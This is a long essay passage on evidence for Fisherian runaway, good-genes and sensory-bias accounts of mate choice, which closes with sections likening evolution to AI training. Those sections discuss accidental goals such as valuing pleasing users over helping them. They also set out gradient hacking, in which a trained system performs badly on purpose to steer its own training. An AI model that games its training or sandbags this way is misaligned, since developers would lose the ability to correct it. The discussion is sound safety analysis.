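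In the two-gene example at the start, after one generation of choice, 11 out of 16 birds with the preference gene also carried the long-tail gene, compared with 9 out of 16 of the others. If a researcher then paired these birds at random, the difference would halve in their chicks, to 21 out of 32 compared with 19 out of 32. A second generation of random pairing would halve it again. Random pairing can also reduce the change in preference in a selection experiment. If a breeder lengthens tails by one unit in each of three generations and G_mf/G_mm starts at 0.3, the preference should rise by 0.9. If random pairing halves G_mf each generation, it will rise by only about 0.53.

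The loss is smaller when the genes sit close together on a chromosome, because they are less likely to separate when an animal makes eggs or sperm. Hosken and Wilson acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the correlation in real animals depends on mate choice, so the size of the underestimate in published studies is also unknown. They recommend letting the animals choose their own mates and working out the family relationships afterwards.

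These objections explain why a small study might miss a real correlation, but they aren't evidence that the correlation exists. The stalk-eyed flies and some of the guppy lines show that it can. In most of the other species studied, the correlation could be anything from zero to moderately strong. Greenfield and colleagues suggest that it may come and go, and that Fisher's process may operate only intermittently. They also consider whether similar processes could work without the correlation. Like the low values in Roff and Fairbairn's simulations, a weak correlation is a bigger problem for the runaway idea than for the idea that history determines preferences.

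The runaway account also requires preferences to be heritable, and this too is uncertain. Sato and Kawata cite heritability estimates of 0.3 from a guppy study and 0.43 (standard error 0.37) from a stickleback study. DuVal and colleagues, who model young females learning their preferences by watching others, say the usual assumption of purely genetic inheritance still lacks widespread support.

### Attractive sons and healthy offspring

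Researchers can also test whether choosy females benefit through their offspring. Prokop, Michalczyk and colleagues (2012), in *Meta-analysis suggests choosy females get sexy sons more than "good genes"*, combined 315 results from 90 studies of 55 species to measure how closely a male's attractiveness was related to his offspring's attractiveness, survival and other traits. Their effect sizes, when small, are nearly equal to correlation coefficients.

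| Trait | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| Sexual attractiveness | 0.42 |
| Physiological traits, such as immunity and condition | 0.40 |
| Life-history traits, such as survival, growth and reproduction | 0.01 |
| Survival alone | 0.06 |

The averages for life-history traits and for survival alone were statistically indistinguishable from zero. A 1999 meta-analysis by Møller and Alatalo had found a small positive correlation of 0.12 between fathers' attractiveness and offspring survival in 22 species. Prokop and colleagues analyzed far more studies and accounted for related species tending to resemble each other.

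They conclude that the evidence supports Fisherian models and is equivocal about good genes. The contrast between 0.42 and 0.01 fits Fisher's view better than the view that attractive males have hardier young. But we would also expect attractive sons if females had a sensory bias towards a heritable ornament, or if they chose males for direct benefits and the ornament happened to be heritable. The result shows that choosy females can gain through their sons' mating success, but not that the preference evolved because of this gain.

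Some of the sons' attractiveness may come from their mothers. In many species, females invest more in their young after mating with an attractive male, for example by putting more resources into their eggs. Well-fed sons may then grow better ornaments, whatever genes they inherited. Only two studies in the meta-analysis, one on guppies and one on junglefowl, measured sons' attractiveness while ruling out this maternal effect, which is too few for a conclusion.

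The evidence against good genes has gaps as well. Of the 49 studies of life-history traits, 36 took place in laboratories, where food is plentiful and predators are absent, so differences that matter in the wild may not show up. The effect on physiological traits also looks like the kind of benefit that Hamilton and Zuk's parasite hypothesis predicts, but it comes from only 11 studies. When Prokop and colleagues restricted the analysis to studies that excluded extra investment by mothers, the average for a broader group of traits that also included behaviour and adult size was 0.26 and no longer statistically significant.

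Achorn and Rosenthal argued more generally in 2020 that many researchers claim to have found good genes without measuring what females prefer or how well their offspring survive, and that some infer a benefit to the female from the burden an ornament places on the male. A burdensome ornament may indicate that its bearer is strong, but his chicks won't necessarily do better. As Davis and Arnocky report, Achorn and Rosenthal also expect that "weak signals of good genes should be the rule" for conspicuous displays, because the lek paradox would be most severe if ornaments revealed genetic quality very accurately.

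The largest synthesis so far is more favourable to indicators. In *Synthesis of nature's extravaganza*, Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues combined the data behind 41 earlier meta-analyses, a total of 7,428 results from 1,196 studies of 375 species. They compared how conspicuous an animal's supposed sexual signals were with many other facts about the animal.

| Compared with conspicuousness | Average correlation |
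|---|---|
| Attractiveness to the opposite sex | 0.33 |
| Quality of territory | 0.24 |
| Body condition | 0.20 |
| Offspring viability or quality | 0.16 |
| Resistance to parasites | 0.12 |
| The animal's own survival | 0.11 |
| Parental care | 0.08 |

All of these averages are positive and vary surprisingly little between groups of animals, so showier animals tend to be in slightly better condition. But the correlations are small. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation, so a female who judged males only by their ornaments would learn very little about how her young would turn out. Pollo and colleagues also found signs that positive results were more likely to be published, both for benefits in general and for condition, so the true correlations may be even smaller.

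The 0.16 figure for offspring doesn't contradict the near-zero effect that Prokop and colleagues found, because it includes what the father does for the young and any extra effort by the mother, as well as inherited genes. Pollo and colleagues say they can't separate direct from genetic benefits. The correlation with territory quality could easily reflect a direct benefit, since a female who settles on a good territory has more food regardless of her mate's genes.

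Pollo and colleagues also found that the signals mates find most attractive are the ones most closely linked to benefits and to condition. We would expect this if females had evolved to pay attention to informative ornaments, while Fisher's process gives no particular reason to expect it. But the data were scarce, and the benefits counted include early pairing and success in fathering young, which an attractive male would achieve simply by being attractive. The link with condition is less circular, though Rodríguez's point that elaborate ornaments come to reflect condition anyway applies here too.

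### The peacock's eyespots

The peacock shows how hard it can be to establish even what females prefer. A male's train has about 150 eyespots on average, one at the end of each long feather. In 1991, Marion Petrie and colleagues reported that males with more eyespots mated more often in a British population. In 1994, Petrie and Tim Halliday removed about 20 eyespots from some males and found that their mating success fell. Petrie also reported that males with more elaborate trains had larger offspring that survived better. For a while, the train seemed a clear example of an ornament that indicates good genes.

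Mariko Takahashi and colleagues then watched a population of 70 to 100 peafowl at a park in Shizuoka, Japan, for seven years and saw a couple of hundred matings. They found no sign that females preferred males with more elaborate trains. In 2008 they suggested that the train was a relic of past sexual selection and that females no longer used it in the same way.

Critics blamed the result on the small population, inbreeding, or females copying each other's choices. Roslyn Dakin, who studied peafowl in North America, answered these objections in a 2011 article on a Carleton University site. She argued that the Japanese population was about as large as those in earlier studies, and that following the same birds for seven years was a strength. Copying should usually amplify any preference females already have, so it would not easily hide one.

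Dakin had meanwhile found, as Petrie had, that clipping eyespots reduced males' mating success. But among males with intact trains, the number of eyespots didn't predict success, which matched Takahashi's finding. Dakin and Robert Montgomerie combined their data with earlier results from Britain and France and proposed that females reject males with very few eyespots and treat the rest more or less alike.

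Suppose females avoid males with fewer than 135 eyespots. In a park where every male has between 140 and 160, an observer can't predict which males will mate by counting eyespots. But a male with 150 falls below the threshold if a researcher clips 20 of them, and he loses most of his chances of mating. The same preference would produce a correlation between eyespots and mating success in a population with more males that have few eyespots. Females in Britain, France, Japan and North America could therefore have the same taste. Dakin allows that tastes might differ between places, but thinks differences in the available males are enough to explain the results.

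Under this explanation, eyespot number is a poor example of runaway selection. If peahens treat nearly all normal males alike, their preference can't be selecting for more eyespots today, although a different preference might have done so in the past. Fisher's process also requires sons to inherit the ornament, and Dakin says that nobody knows how much genes contribute to the differences in eyespot number in these studies. Males in her populations steadily lost eyespots during the season, so wear may account for much of the variation.

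The evidence that the train indicates quality is also mixed. Davis and Arnocky describe a study in which males with longer trains were in better body condition, but the number and size of their eyespots were unrelated to condition. Males with longer trains did better on one measure of immune function and worse on another. Even the finding about healthier offspring has more than one explanation, because peahens vary the resources they put into their eggs according to the male's eyespots.

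The train may not be much of a burden, either. Davis and Arnocky cite research that found no reduction in how well peacocks move, and note that most mammals that hunt birds can't distinguish the colours that make the feathers vivid to us. If the burden is small, the train is a weaker example of a handicap than Zahavi supposed, and a weaker example of an ornament that runaway selection has carried far past what is best for survival.

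In any year most peacocks don't mate, so peahens are evidently choosing males by some trait. It may be another feature of the train, such as its colour, or some part of the male's behaviour. Decades of research have not settled which trait peahens prefer, and the preference is difficult to explain until we know.

### Whether arbitrary beauty should be the default

When the evidence is this mixed, the conclusion depends heavily on which explanation bears the burden of proof. Prum's null model puts that burden on adaptive explanations. Davis and Arnocky point out that supporters of the handicap hypothesis can interpret almost any result in its favour, since they can take good health in showy males as a sign of good genes and poor health as a sign that the ornament is a real handicap. One advantage of Prum's null model is that a biologist who accepted it would have to say in advance which result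 would count against good genes.

The philosopher Karen Kovaka argues in *Mate Choice and Null Models* (2020) that even if biologists adopted Prum's proposal, it would justify more modest conclusions than he claims. Those conclusions depend on what a researcher could infer from keeping or rejecting the null model.

Suppose a study of 40 males finds no correlation between their tail length and their chicks' survival, so the researcher keeps the null model. With a sample that small, the result is compatible with any true correlation between about −0.3 and 0.3, including the 0.12 that Møller and Alatalo reported. The study gives no good reason to think the ornament is meaningless.

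If another study finds that choosy hens raise fewer young, the researcher rejects the basic null model, which has no such penalty. That doesn't show that long tails indicate health, because either biased mutation or a sensory bias that helps hens find food could maintain a useless preference despite the penalty.

Kovaka also argues that biologists can't yet estimate the model's parameters well enough to make the proposal useful in practice. They would need to measure more than the genetic correlation, because even a tiny penalty for choosing eventually collapses Lande's line of equilibria. With the earlier value of k = 0.0001, a hen with a preference of 2.5 raises only 0.03% fewer young than an indifferent hen, a difference no field study could detect. A researcher could therefore take every practical measurement of a species and still not know whether the null model applies to it.

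Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not null enough*, object to this reasoning more generally. In ecology and animal psychology, the fields they studied, researchers also call one hypothesis the "null" because it is simpler and accept it until evidence refutes it. They argue that simplicity doesn't justify this special treatment. In a statistical test, the design of the experiment can justify it. For example, if a researcher assigns a drug at random and the drug does nothing, the treated and untreated groups should differ only by chance. No similar procedure makes useless preferences the expected outcome of evolution. Lindsay and colleagues propose receiver bias as a rival null model, which adds to the doubt because two incompatible hypotheses can't both be the default.

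Prum's proposal is still a useful warning against assuming that every ornament signals something. But it is better to compare the accounts directly and accept that, for many species, nobody knows which is right. Biologists would then have to show case by case that preferences are arbitrary, instead of assuming it by default.

### Ingredients of a runaway and finished ornaments

The evidence for the conditions Fisher's process requires is much stronger than the evidence for the results it predicts. There is good evidence that females of many species choose mates by their ornaments, and that attractive males tend to have attractive sons, although mothers' investment may explain part of the resemblance. The evidence that preferences are heritable is weaker and differs even between populations of guppies. A genetic correlation between preference and ornament clearly exists in stalk-eyed flies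 and probably in some guppies, but biologists have not shown that it is common or usually strong.

None of this work showed a preference and an ornament driving each other further at a growing rate. This is consistent with Fisher's theory, since he expected runaways to be brief and most living species to have finished theirs, but it also makes the theory hard to test. To show that a runaway produced a particular ornament, biologists would need evidence that the preference and the ornament grew together, that their genes were linked closely enough at the time to drive a runaway, and that neither a benefit to the females nor a sensory bias explains the growth. The evidence for every ornament discussed here, including the peacock's train, falls far short of this standard.

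The indicator account has broader support but explains less than its defenders once hoped. On average, showy males are slightly healthier and hold better territories, so some preferences probably track something useful. The evidence that these males pass on better genes for survival is weak, and the correlations are small enough that many preferences may bring the chooser no benefit. Sensory bias has the clearest experimental support as an explanation of how some preferences began, but only in a limited number of species.

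Biologists therefore have good reason to think that some mate preferences are useless to the chooser, but much less reason to think that most are. A useless preference can arise without a runaway, so the first premise of the argument about accidental goals could be true even if runaways are rare. The experiments on benefits and genetic correlations don't show whether these preferences are also accidents of history, because they don't test what would have happened if a population had evolved from a different starting point.

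## Whether evolution would produce the same preferences again

A useless preference isn't always an accident of history, as the biased-mutation model showed. Biologists can't rerun the peacock's evolution to see whether peahens would end up with the same preference, so they compare related populations that evolved separately, or run simulations with starting points they control.

### Populations that go separate ways

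Male bowerbirds court females at bowers, which they build from sticks and decorate with objects they collect. In one population of the Vogelkop bowerbird of New Guinea, males build a roofed hut and decorate it in bright colours. In another, they build a plainer tower and use drab objects. Albert Uy and Gerald Borgia found in experiments that males from the two populations prefer different colours, so the difference in decoration doesn't come only from which objects are available. In the population with the more elaborate display, females preferred the features that set the local bowers apart. Yet the two populations differed very little genetically, which suggests that they separated recently.

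We would expect this if tastes can change direction quickly, but it doesn't show that the change was an accident. The evidence about females comes from only one of the populations. The populations also live in different places, where differences in light or vegetation could favour different displays. And if bowerbirds learn their tastes from one another, those tastes could diverge with hardly any genetic change, and Lande's equations wouldn't apply.

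A simulation can give every population the same surroundings. In *Evolutionary wanderlust*, Miller and Todd (1993) simulated 100 animals with two traits each, such as antenna size and wing colour. We can picture the population as a cluster of points on a map, with bigger antennae further east and greener wings further north. Each animal's genes set the direction of its preference. An animal whose preference pointed north-east wanted a mate with bigger antennae and greener wings than its own parent had. The mate also had to accept, and mates preferred animals similar to their own parents.

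At first Miller and Todd left out natural selection and pointed every preference north-east. The population headed that way for about 200 generations. Then the preferences slowly turned north and, after generation 250, west, and the population followed. Nothing favoured the new directions, but in such a small population chance was enough to turn the preferences. Once most animals preferred a new direction, the animals that lay in that direction found more mates.

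Miller and Todd then gave animals nearer the south-west corner a better chance of becoming parents. They ran this version twice, for 500 generations each time, with preferences initially pointing away from the corner in the first run and towards it in the second. Both populations reached the corner, the first in about 200 generations and the second within 50, but neither stayed there. In the first run, preferences pointed in all directions by generation 378, and the animals had moved well to the north by generation 450.

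The initial preference therefore affected how quickly each population reached the corner, while chance determined where it went afterwards. But part of the wandering came from the model's design. Miller and Todd set a minimum length for the preferences, so the choosing animal always wanted a mate unlike its parent, and no population could settle. Drift is also much stronger among 100 animals than in most wild populations.

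Preferences can keep changing even without genetic drift. In 1998, Pomiankowski and Iwasa modeled females with preferences for several ornaments at once. Depending on the conditions, the preferences either settled at a stable point or kept changing indefinitely. If they keep changing, two populations with the same genetics and environment can look different because they are at different stages of that change.

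The earlier one-ornament example with G_mf = 0.7 and a cost of k = 0.01 behaves similarly. Hens take nearly 380 generations to go from liking long tails to liking short ones and back. Two populations half a cycle apart would have opposite tastes, but these contingent differences wouldn't persist, because about 190 generations later each population would have the kind of taste the other has now.

### Why ornaments are usually large

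Lande's equations treat long and short tails alike, so we might expect as many unusually small ornaments as large ones. Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski (2013), in *Signaling efficacy drives the evolution of larger sexual ornaments by sexual selection*, reviewed mate-choice experiments and found that unusually small ones are very rare. Some ornaments can't shrink below the best size for survival because that size is zero, as when a bird would survive best with no crest. But many body parts could shrink below their best size, and they hardly ever do.

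Tazzyman and colleagues explain the shortage of small ornaments by proposing that large ones work better as signals. In the stable example, with G_mf = 0.3, suppose hens have trouble telling short tails apart, so that b, the strength of sexual selection, is only 0.05 when they prefer short tails, compared with 0.2 when they prefer long ones. The population that starts at y = −1 then ends with tails about 0.6 units below the optimum, while the one that starts at y = 1 still ends 5 units above it. Their preferences end at about −1.2 and 2.5. So even if half of all populations started with a preference for short tails, nearly all the striking ornaments would be long. A shortage of small ornaments is weak evidence about what females prefer, so researchers have to test the preferences directly.

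Ryan and Anne Keddy-Hector surveyed such tests in 1992. Females mostly preferred signals that were louder, larger or brighter than average, and seldom preferred weaker ones. This is strong evidence that the direction of a preference isn't random, but it doesn't explain why. A loud call is easier to notice, but it may also be harder for a sickly male to produce. The pattern may also partly reflect what researchers choose to study. If females of some species liked short tails, a biologist might never think of the tail as an ornament.

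Researchers have also tested whether animals with very different histories share the same tastes. In a study published in 2026, people listened to pairs of calls from 16 species, including frogs, birds, mammals and insects, and picked the call they liked more. PsyPost's *Global experiment supports Darwin's century-old hunch about auditory aesthetics* explains that earlier field studies had established which call the females preferred, but the listeners didn't know which it was. Some pairs contained natural calls, while in others researchers had altered a feature such as pitch. UT Austin's *Which Mating Call to Choose?* reports that people's tastes agreed with the animals'.

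People don't choose mates by frog calls, so the history of frog courtship can't explain why people like the same calls that frogs do. General properties of hearing and brains are a more likely reason. These properties would make some preferences fairly predictable, though individual species could still differ despite broad agreement.

Mizuno and Soma (2023), in *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches*, looked for a visual preference shared across one family of birds. The family has 134 species of small, mainly seed-eating finches, including the zebra finch, and about a quarter have white dots in their plumage. Mizuno and Soma tested 95 birds from 12 species, putting each bird alone in a cage for an hour with printed patterns of white dots and white stripes and counting how often it looked at each.

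Hungry birds directed an estimated 61.5% of their looks at the dots (margin of error about 51% to 70%). When the birds had food, the estimate was 56.1%, which could easily be due to chance. In the nine species with birds of both sexes, the preference was significant whether or not the birds were hungry, and males and females didn't differ significantly. The preference also didn't differ significantly between species with and without dots, or between species that do and don't eat termites and similar prey, which are whitish and round.

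Mizuno and Soma infer that the finches inherited an interest in dots from a common ancestor, which probably used it to find seeds and had no dots in its own plumage. The evidence for this is thin. They put the probability that a hungry ancestor preferred dots at 62%, and one of the 12 species contributed only one bird. The study also measured how the birds looked at printed patterns, not how they chose mates.

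Even if Mizuno and Soma are right, the 12 species don't count as 12 separate cases of the preference evolving. If they all inherited it from one ancestor, it evolved once and then persisted. To show that a preference would evolve again, biologists need lineages that acquired it independently.

### Predictable tastes and unpredictable ornaments

The general direction of a preference seems easier to predict than the ornament that evolves. Ord (2026), in *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, compares three kinds of fish in which females prefer large males. A larger body is difficult to grow, and males of each kind have evolved a different way to look bigger. Swordtails have the sword, sailfin mollies have an enlarged fin on the back, and mosquitofish have a large gonopodium, the fin with which males transfer sperm. A sword might have worked for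 the mollies too, since female mollies in a 2016 experiment that Ord cites preferred videos of males with a digitally added sword. The two populations of bowerbirds might likewise share a broad preference that different bowers satisfy, but nobody has shown that they do.

Ord finds surprisingly few well-supported cases in which distantly related animals have independently evolved the same signal, and says this could be due to a lack of research. Among the exceptions are frogs that live in noisy places, which have independently evolved foot-waving threat displays at least six times. But nearly two-thirds of the reported cases of convergence, in signals and other traits, involve species from the same family. Such species start with similar bodies and genes, so they are more likely to evolve in the same way.

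Surroundings can make the details more predictable. *Species-specific sexual plumage* reports that closely related birds living in the same area tend to have more similar sexual plumage than expected by chance, probably because they signal in similar conditions. Endler and Basolo argue that studying what makes a signal efficient lets biologists make testable predictions about the direction in which it will evolve.

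Chance can also make populations diverge even when they start out identical and live in identical surroundings. Ord describes an experiment in which Wischmann and colleagues (2012) let several populations of robots forage in matching arenas. Each robot had coloured lights, a neural network and an artificial genome, and could detect the food only when directly over it. The robots evolved to show one another where the food was by flashing their lights. One could have predicted that a signal would be useful, but whether a population used one colour or two depended on the order in which new behaviours had arisen.

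Whether a preference looks contingent depends on how precisely we describe it. A general liking for large or loud males is common enough that it would probably evolve again. A liking for one particular kind of bower may well be an accident, even if it is part of a broader taste that is not accidental.

### Neural networks with different ancestors

Neural networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can give them different histories and then the same final task. Enquist and Arak's networks evolved to recognise crude pictures of birds, while Steven Phelps and Ryan used a real signal, the call of the túngara frog. They reported in *Neural networks predict response biases of female túngara frogs* (1998) that networks evolved to recognise this call also predicted very accurately how females would respond to many unfamiliar calls.

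Phelps and Ryan (2000), in *History influences signal recognition*, then varied the networks' ancestry. Each lineage of networks evolved to recognise a sequence of different calls, ending with the túngara call. Each stage began with the networks that the previous stage had produced, so earlier solutions could affect later ones. Some sequences were closer than others to the calls that biologists think the frog's ancestors made.

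The networks became equally good at recognising the túngara call whatever their history, but networks with different histories responded differently to calls they had never encountered. Phelps and Ryan compared these responses with those of live females. The closer a network's history was to the frog's presumed history, the better its responses predicted the females' responses.

A simple example shows how an earlier task can leave a mark on a network that performs the final task perfectly. Suppose a network listens for two features, a falling pitch and a long duration. It adds w₁ to its score if the pitch falls and w₂ if the call is long, and it recognises a call when the score is 1. The túngara call has both features and background noise has neither, so the network succeeds whenever

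w₁ + w₂ = 1

As in Lande's model, the equally good solutions form a line. A lineage that previously had to recognise short calls with a falling pitch could arrive at the final task with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. It would already recognise the túngara call, so selection would not change the weights. A lineage that previously had to recognise long calls with a steady pitch could arrive with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Both networks recognise the túngara call equally well, but only the first recognises a short call with a falling pitch.

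In 2001, Phelps, Ryan and Stanley Rand tested whether frogs also have such leftover responses. Networks that had evolved through a sequence of ancestral calls were biased towards calls like those of their ancestors. Live females also responded strongly to sounds resembling the reconstructed call of a recent ancestor. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* argues that such leftovers can make particular later changes more likely, because a change in conditions may give an old behaviour a new use. A species' history could then affect which ornament succeeds next, as well as how females respond now.

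The comparison with frogs depends on reconstructed ancestral calls, and Ron's later revision of the family tree makes such reconstructions less certain. The difference between the networks doesn't depend on the tree, since they all ended with the same task and still responded differently to new calls. But selection had not acted on the networks' responses to those calls. In frogs, selection could remove some leftover responses, because a female that approaches the wrong species may waste her eggs.

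*A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model* (Fuller, 2009) suggests that selection can override history. Fuller evolved networks that had both foraging and mating preferences. Selecting for a preference for food of one colour also led the networks to prefer mates of a similar colour, but this effect was small and inconsistent, and it didn't constrain later evolution when both preferences evolved together.

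The two sets of simulations are compatible if history matters most for responses that selection isn't acting on. Preferences that make no difference to a female's fitness, like those along Lande's line of equilibria, would then be the most likely to be accidents of history.

### An experiment that could settle the question

In a direct test, researchers would start several animal populations with different mate preferences, keep them in identical conditions and let the animals choose mates for many generations. The populations' preferences should converge if the conditions determine them and stay different if history does. The test would need several populations for each starting preference, because even populations with the same start could diverge by chance.

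They would also have to choose carefully how to create the starting difference. Wilkinson and Reillo changed the preferences of stalk-eyed flies by selecting males. In Lande's model, a population at equilibrium returns to its original preference after this kind of selection stops, as it did after the hard winter in the earlier example. Selecting females by their preferences would avoid this problem, because it can move a population to a different part of the line of equilibria.

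Suppose researchers do this in the stable example (G_mf = 0.3 and G_ff = 1), starting with both preference and tail length at zero. They select females until the average preference is 1 in one population and −1 in the other. The genetic correlation also shifts average tail length, to 0.3 and −0.3. They then stop selecting and measure the gap between the populations' average preferences.

| Generations after selection stops | Gap if choosing has no cost | Gap if k = 0.01 |
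|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.85 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 3.42 | 2.74 |
| 50 | 4.22 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 4.51 | 0.60 |

The gap grows for the first 20 generations whether or not choosing lowers fitness. A researcher who stopped then might conclude that the difference was permanent, even if the populations were about to converge. When choosing does lower fitness, the gap is close to its original size again after 50 generations and has mostly disappeared after 100. A smaller effect on fitness would require an even longer experiment.

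The breeding experiments described earlier were much shorter and had a different purpose. Wilkinson and Reillo measured the response to selection, not what happened after it stopped. Hall and colleagues selected female guppies by their preferences, but the preferences didn't respond, so they never had populations with different starting preferences to follow.

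## The case that trained AI would also acquire accidental goals

Nobody has shown by experiment whether mate preferences are accidents of history, but the argument about AI rests on the more general point that optimization constrains only what it measures. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters (the numbers that determine its responses) to reduce measured error. Suppose two networks have different goals but behave identically in every situation that comes up in training. They get the same score, so which one the developers end up with depends on history, such as the network's random starting parameters or the order of the training examples. The difference may not show until the network faces a situation where the two goals lead to different actions.

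### A line of equally good networks

Lande's line of equilibria is a biological model of this freedom. When being choosy does a hen no harm, hens with different tastes raise equally many young, and a population's final preference depends on where it started. Applying the model to AI is a reconstruction, since Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Ryan Kidd all compare AI training with evolution in words, without Lande's equations.

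Suppose a network rates replies to a user. It adds w₁ to the rating if the reply helps the user and w₂ if the reply pleases the user. In training, every reply does both or neither, and the developers want a rating of 1 for the replies that do both. The error on those replies is

error = (1 − w₁ − w₂)²

Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero error, so the perfect solutions form a line. The error depends only on the sum of the weights, so gradient descent always changes both by the same amount, and their difference keeps its initial value.

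| | Weights at the start | Weights after training | Rating of a reply that pleases but doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | w₁ = 0.6, w₂ = 0 | w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second network | w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0.6 | w₁ = 0.2, w₂ = 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both networks score perfectly on the developers' measure, but the second has mostly learned to value pleasing people. Training preserved the initial difference between them without enlarging it, whereas selection in Lande's model widened initial differences.

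An accidental goal could persist even if training doesn't favour it exactly as much as the alternative. In Lande's model, the line of equilibria eventually collapses if choosing mates lowers females' fitness, but this takes thousands of generations when the effect is very small. Similarly, if training favours one goal only slightly, developers may stop training long before the other has disappeared.

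### Squirrels, sugar and ice cream

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from evolved drives in general, using the example of squirrels that hoard nuts. Squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more winters, so the urge spread, although a squirrel need not know that winter is coming. In a few studies, squirrels failed to recover 70% or more of the nuts they hid. A squirrel that wanted only to pass on its genes, and understood how, could have planned its stores better.

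Yudkowsky asked in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, why evolution didn't give organisms the concept of genetic fitness and let them work out the rest. Such an organism would stop eating fatty food once it learned that doing so no longer improved its fitness. The squirrel example suggests that evolution produced a simple urge instead because that was much easier, and because squirrels' ancestors had to survive winter long before any of them had a brain that could understand it. Human taste buds similarly evolved when sweetness was a good guide to nutrition, which it no longer is in a supermarket.

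Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent works much the same way, by strengthening whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. They point out that "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" can fit the training data equally well, as in the example with two weights. They expect a superintelligence trained this way to end up with a variety of misdirected drives.

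But these proxies differ from the useless preferences in Lande's model. Hoarding feeds squirrels, and a sweet tooth once led people to calories, so both drives have a useful target, as the guppies' attraction to orange fruit does. And if gradient descent reliably finds the easiest proxy, separate training runs should tend to find the same one. The goal would be unintended but not accidental, much like the preference for long tails that biased mutation produced from any starting point. To show that the goal would also be accidental, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further argument that it depends on history.

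*Human Values Are Contingent*, another essay on the book's website, offers the guess that empathy began as a side effect of a mental shortcut. On this account, our ancestors needed to predict one another's behaviour, and the easiest way was for each to use its own brain as a model of the others. The model was never fully separate from the ancestor's own feelings, which is why we wince when somebody else drops a rock on their toe. An AI system can't take the same shortcut, because it doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use as a model.

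Yudkowsky and Soares imagine other species that might have evolved differently. Aliens that were good at arithmetic before they lived in large groups might have evolved exact instincts about kinship, with no general goodwill. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders. They add that culture made human values even more contingent, since the campaign against slavery drew on the Christian belief that God made all people. This history is plausible, but there is only one human species to study, so nobody can check how often another history would have led to the same values.

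Neither essay discusses ornaments or runaway selection. The closest remark is that romantic love is a distant echo of our ancestors' mating patterns.

The book's best-known example is about food. Aliens who knew how human taste evolved might predict that we would like something fatty, sweet and salty, but bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well as ice cream. The LessWrong post *And it was surprisingly good* reports a tasting of the bear fat by about ten people. Six of them rated both it and ice cream out of ten, and each food averaged 8.5. The tasters were volunteers comparing the bear fat with their memory of ice cream, so the result doesn't show that the two are equally popular, but it does suggest that the aliens' prediction about taste was reasonable. They would have failed to predict which food people mass-produce, though a commenter argued that even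 this was fairly predictable, because cows are much easier to farm than bears.

Falk Lieder, commenting in January 2026 on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, similarly thought that the human liking for ice cream, artificial sweeteners and sex with contraception was predictable from natural selection under constraints. The disagreement is partly about how precisely to describe a preference. Evolution may have made a liking for sweet, fatty food very likely, while the liking for ice cream in particular was a matter of chance. Similarly, a broad liking for large males can lead to swords in one group of fish and enlarged fins in another. The details could matter more for AI than for food. Developers might correctly predict that a system will want some form of human approval, but not whether it will seek that approval by helping people or by manipulating them.

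### Runaway selection and gradient hacking

Kidd (2022), an AI safety researcher, argues from mate choice. *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* compares the peacock's train with gradient hacking, a problem that might arise in a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the one the developers measured in training. In gradient hacking, such a system would steer its own training to protect or achieve its objective.

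A gradient hacker might do this in several ways. It could perform badly whenever training moved its parameters in a way that threatened its objective, so that a real improvement looked like a mistake. It could perform well only after training made a change that served its objective. Or, if it learned by trial and error, it could seek out only experiences that left its objective unchanged.

Kidd concludes that runaway selection isn't gradient hacking, because no agent directs it, but sees several similarities. Natural selection gets only slow and sparse feedback, through deaths, about which males are fit, while a hen can judge a tail at a glance, so a visible proxy can quickly come to dominate selection. Hens' choices then keep tails from shrinking, because a cock with a smaller tail would be more agile and more likely to survive but would find fewer mates. This resembles the first kind of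 gradient hacking, in which a penalty hides the benefit of an improvement. Peacocks would also do especially badly if they moved somewhere with more predators or less food, as an AI system with a proxy goal might fail in conditions unlike its training.

The comparison is misleading where Kidd writes that runaway selection lowers the peacock's fitness, because this is true only if fitness means survival. While a runaway lasts, long-tailed peacocks leave more descendants, so selection continues to favour them. A gradient hacker, by contrast, would prevent training from finding parameters that score better on the developers' measure.

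Kidd concedes other differences. Runaway selection can exaggerate almost any trait, not just harmful ones. Gradient descent changes a single network, so there is no population of choosers whose shared preference could keep a trait popular. Evolution is also probably noisier and more likely to get stuck at a solution that is better only than similar ones, so it's unclear whether gradient descent would get stuck with anything as bad as an oversized tail.

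The claim that survives is about path dependence. Kidd suggests that researchers who find a dominant trait in an AI system shouldn't assume it serves a purpose. Kidd also suggests that a search that makes only small local improvements might produce something like gradient hacking without the system scheming, and proposes making the pressure from training stronger than any pressure from a proxy within the system, just as harsh predation would keep tails short.

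### Where the feedback comes from

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?* doubted that a runaway could happen. Suppose a trait value of 0 is best for survival, but most females prefer males with a value of 0.5. A female who wants attractive sons should aim for 0.5, and one who also wants them to survive should aim a little lower. This pulls preferences back towards 0, so the feedback seems negative.

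One reply was that the trait might keep indicating general fitness, so preferring more of it stayed useful in every generation. Another was that strong selection might build enough momentum to carry females' preferences past the point where the trait became harmful. The commenter answered that selection on the females should then stop this.

A clearer answer is that the commenter describes an absolute preference, and Roff and Fairbairn never saw a runaway with preferences of that kind. Positive feedback arises much more easily with relative preferences, where females prefer males who exceed the current average, because the females' target moves as the males change.

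The preference doesn't return to 0 in the commenter's example either. If it stays at 0.5, with b = 0.2 and c = 0.1 as before, males settle at about 0.33. There, males slightly above and slightly below the average do equally well, counting both matings and deaths, so a female gains nothing by changing her taste. The commenter is right that this isn't a runaway, but a useless preference can persist without one.

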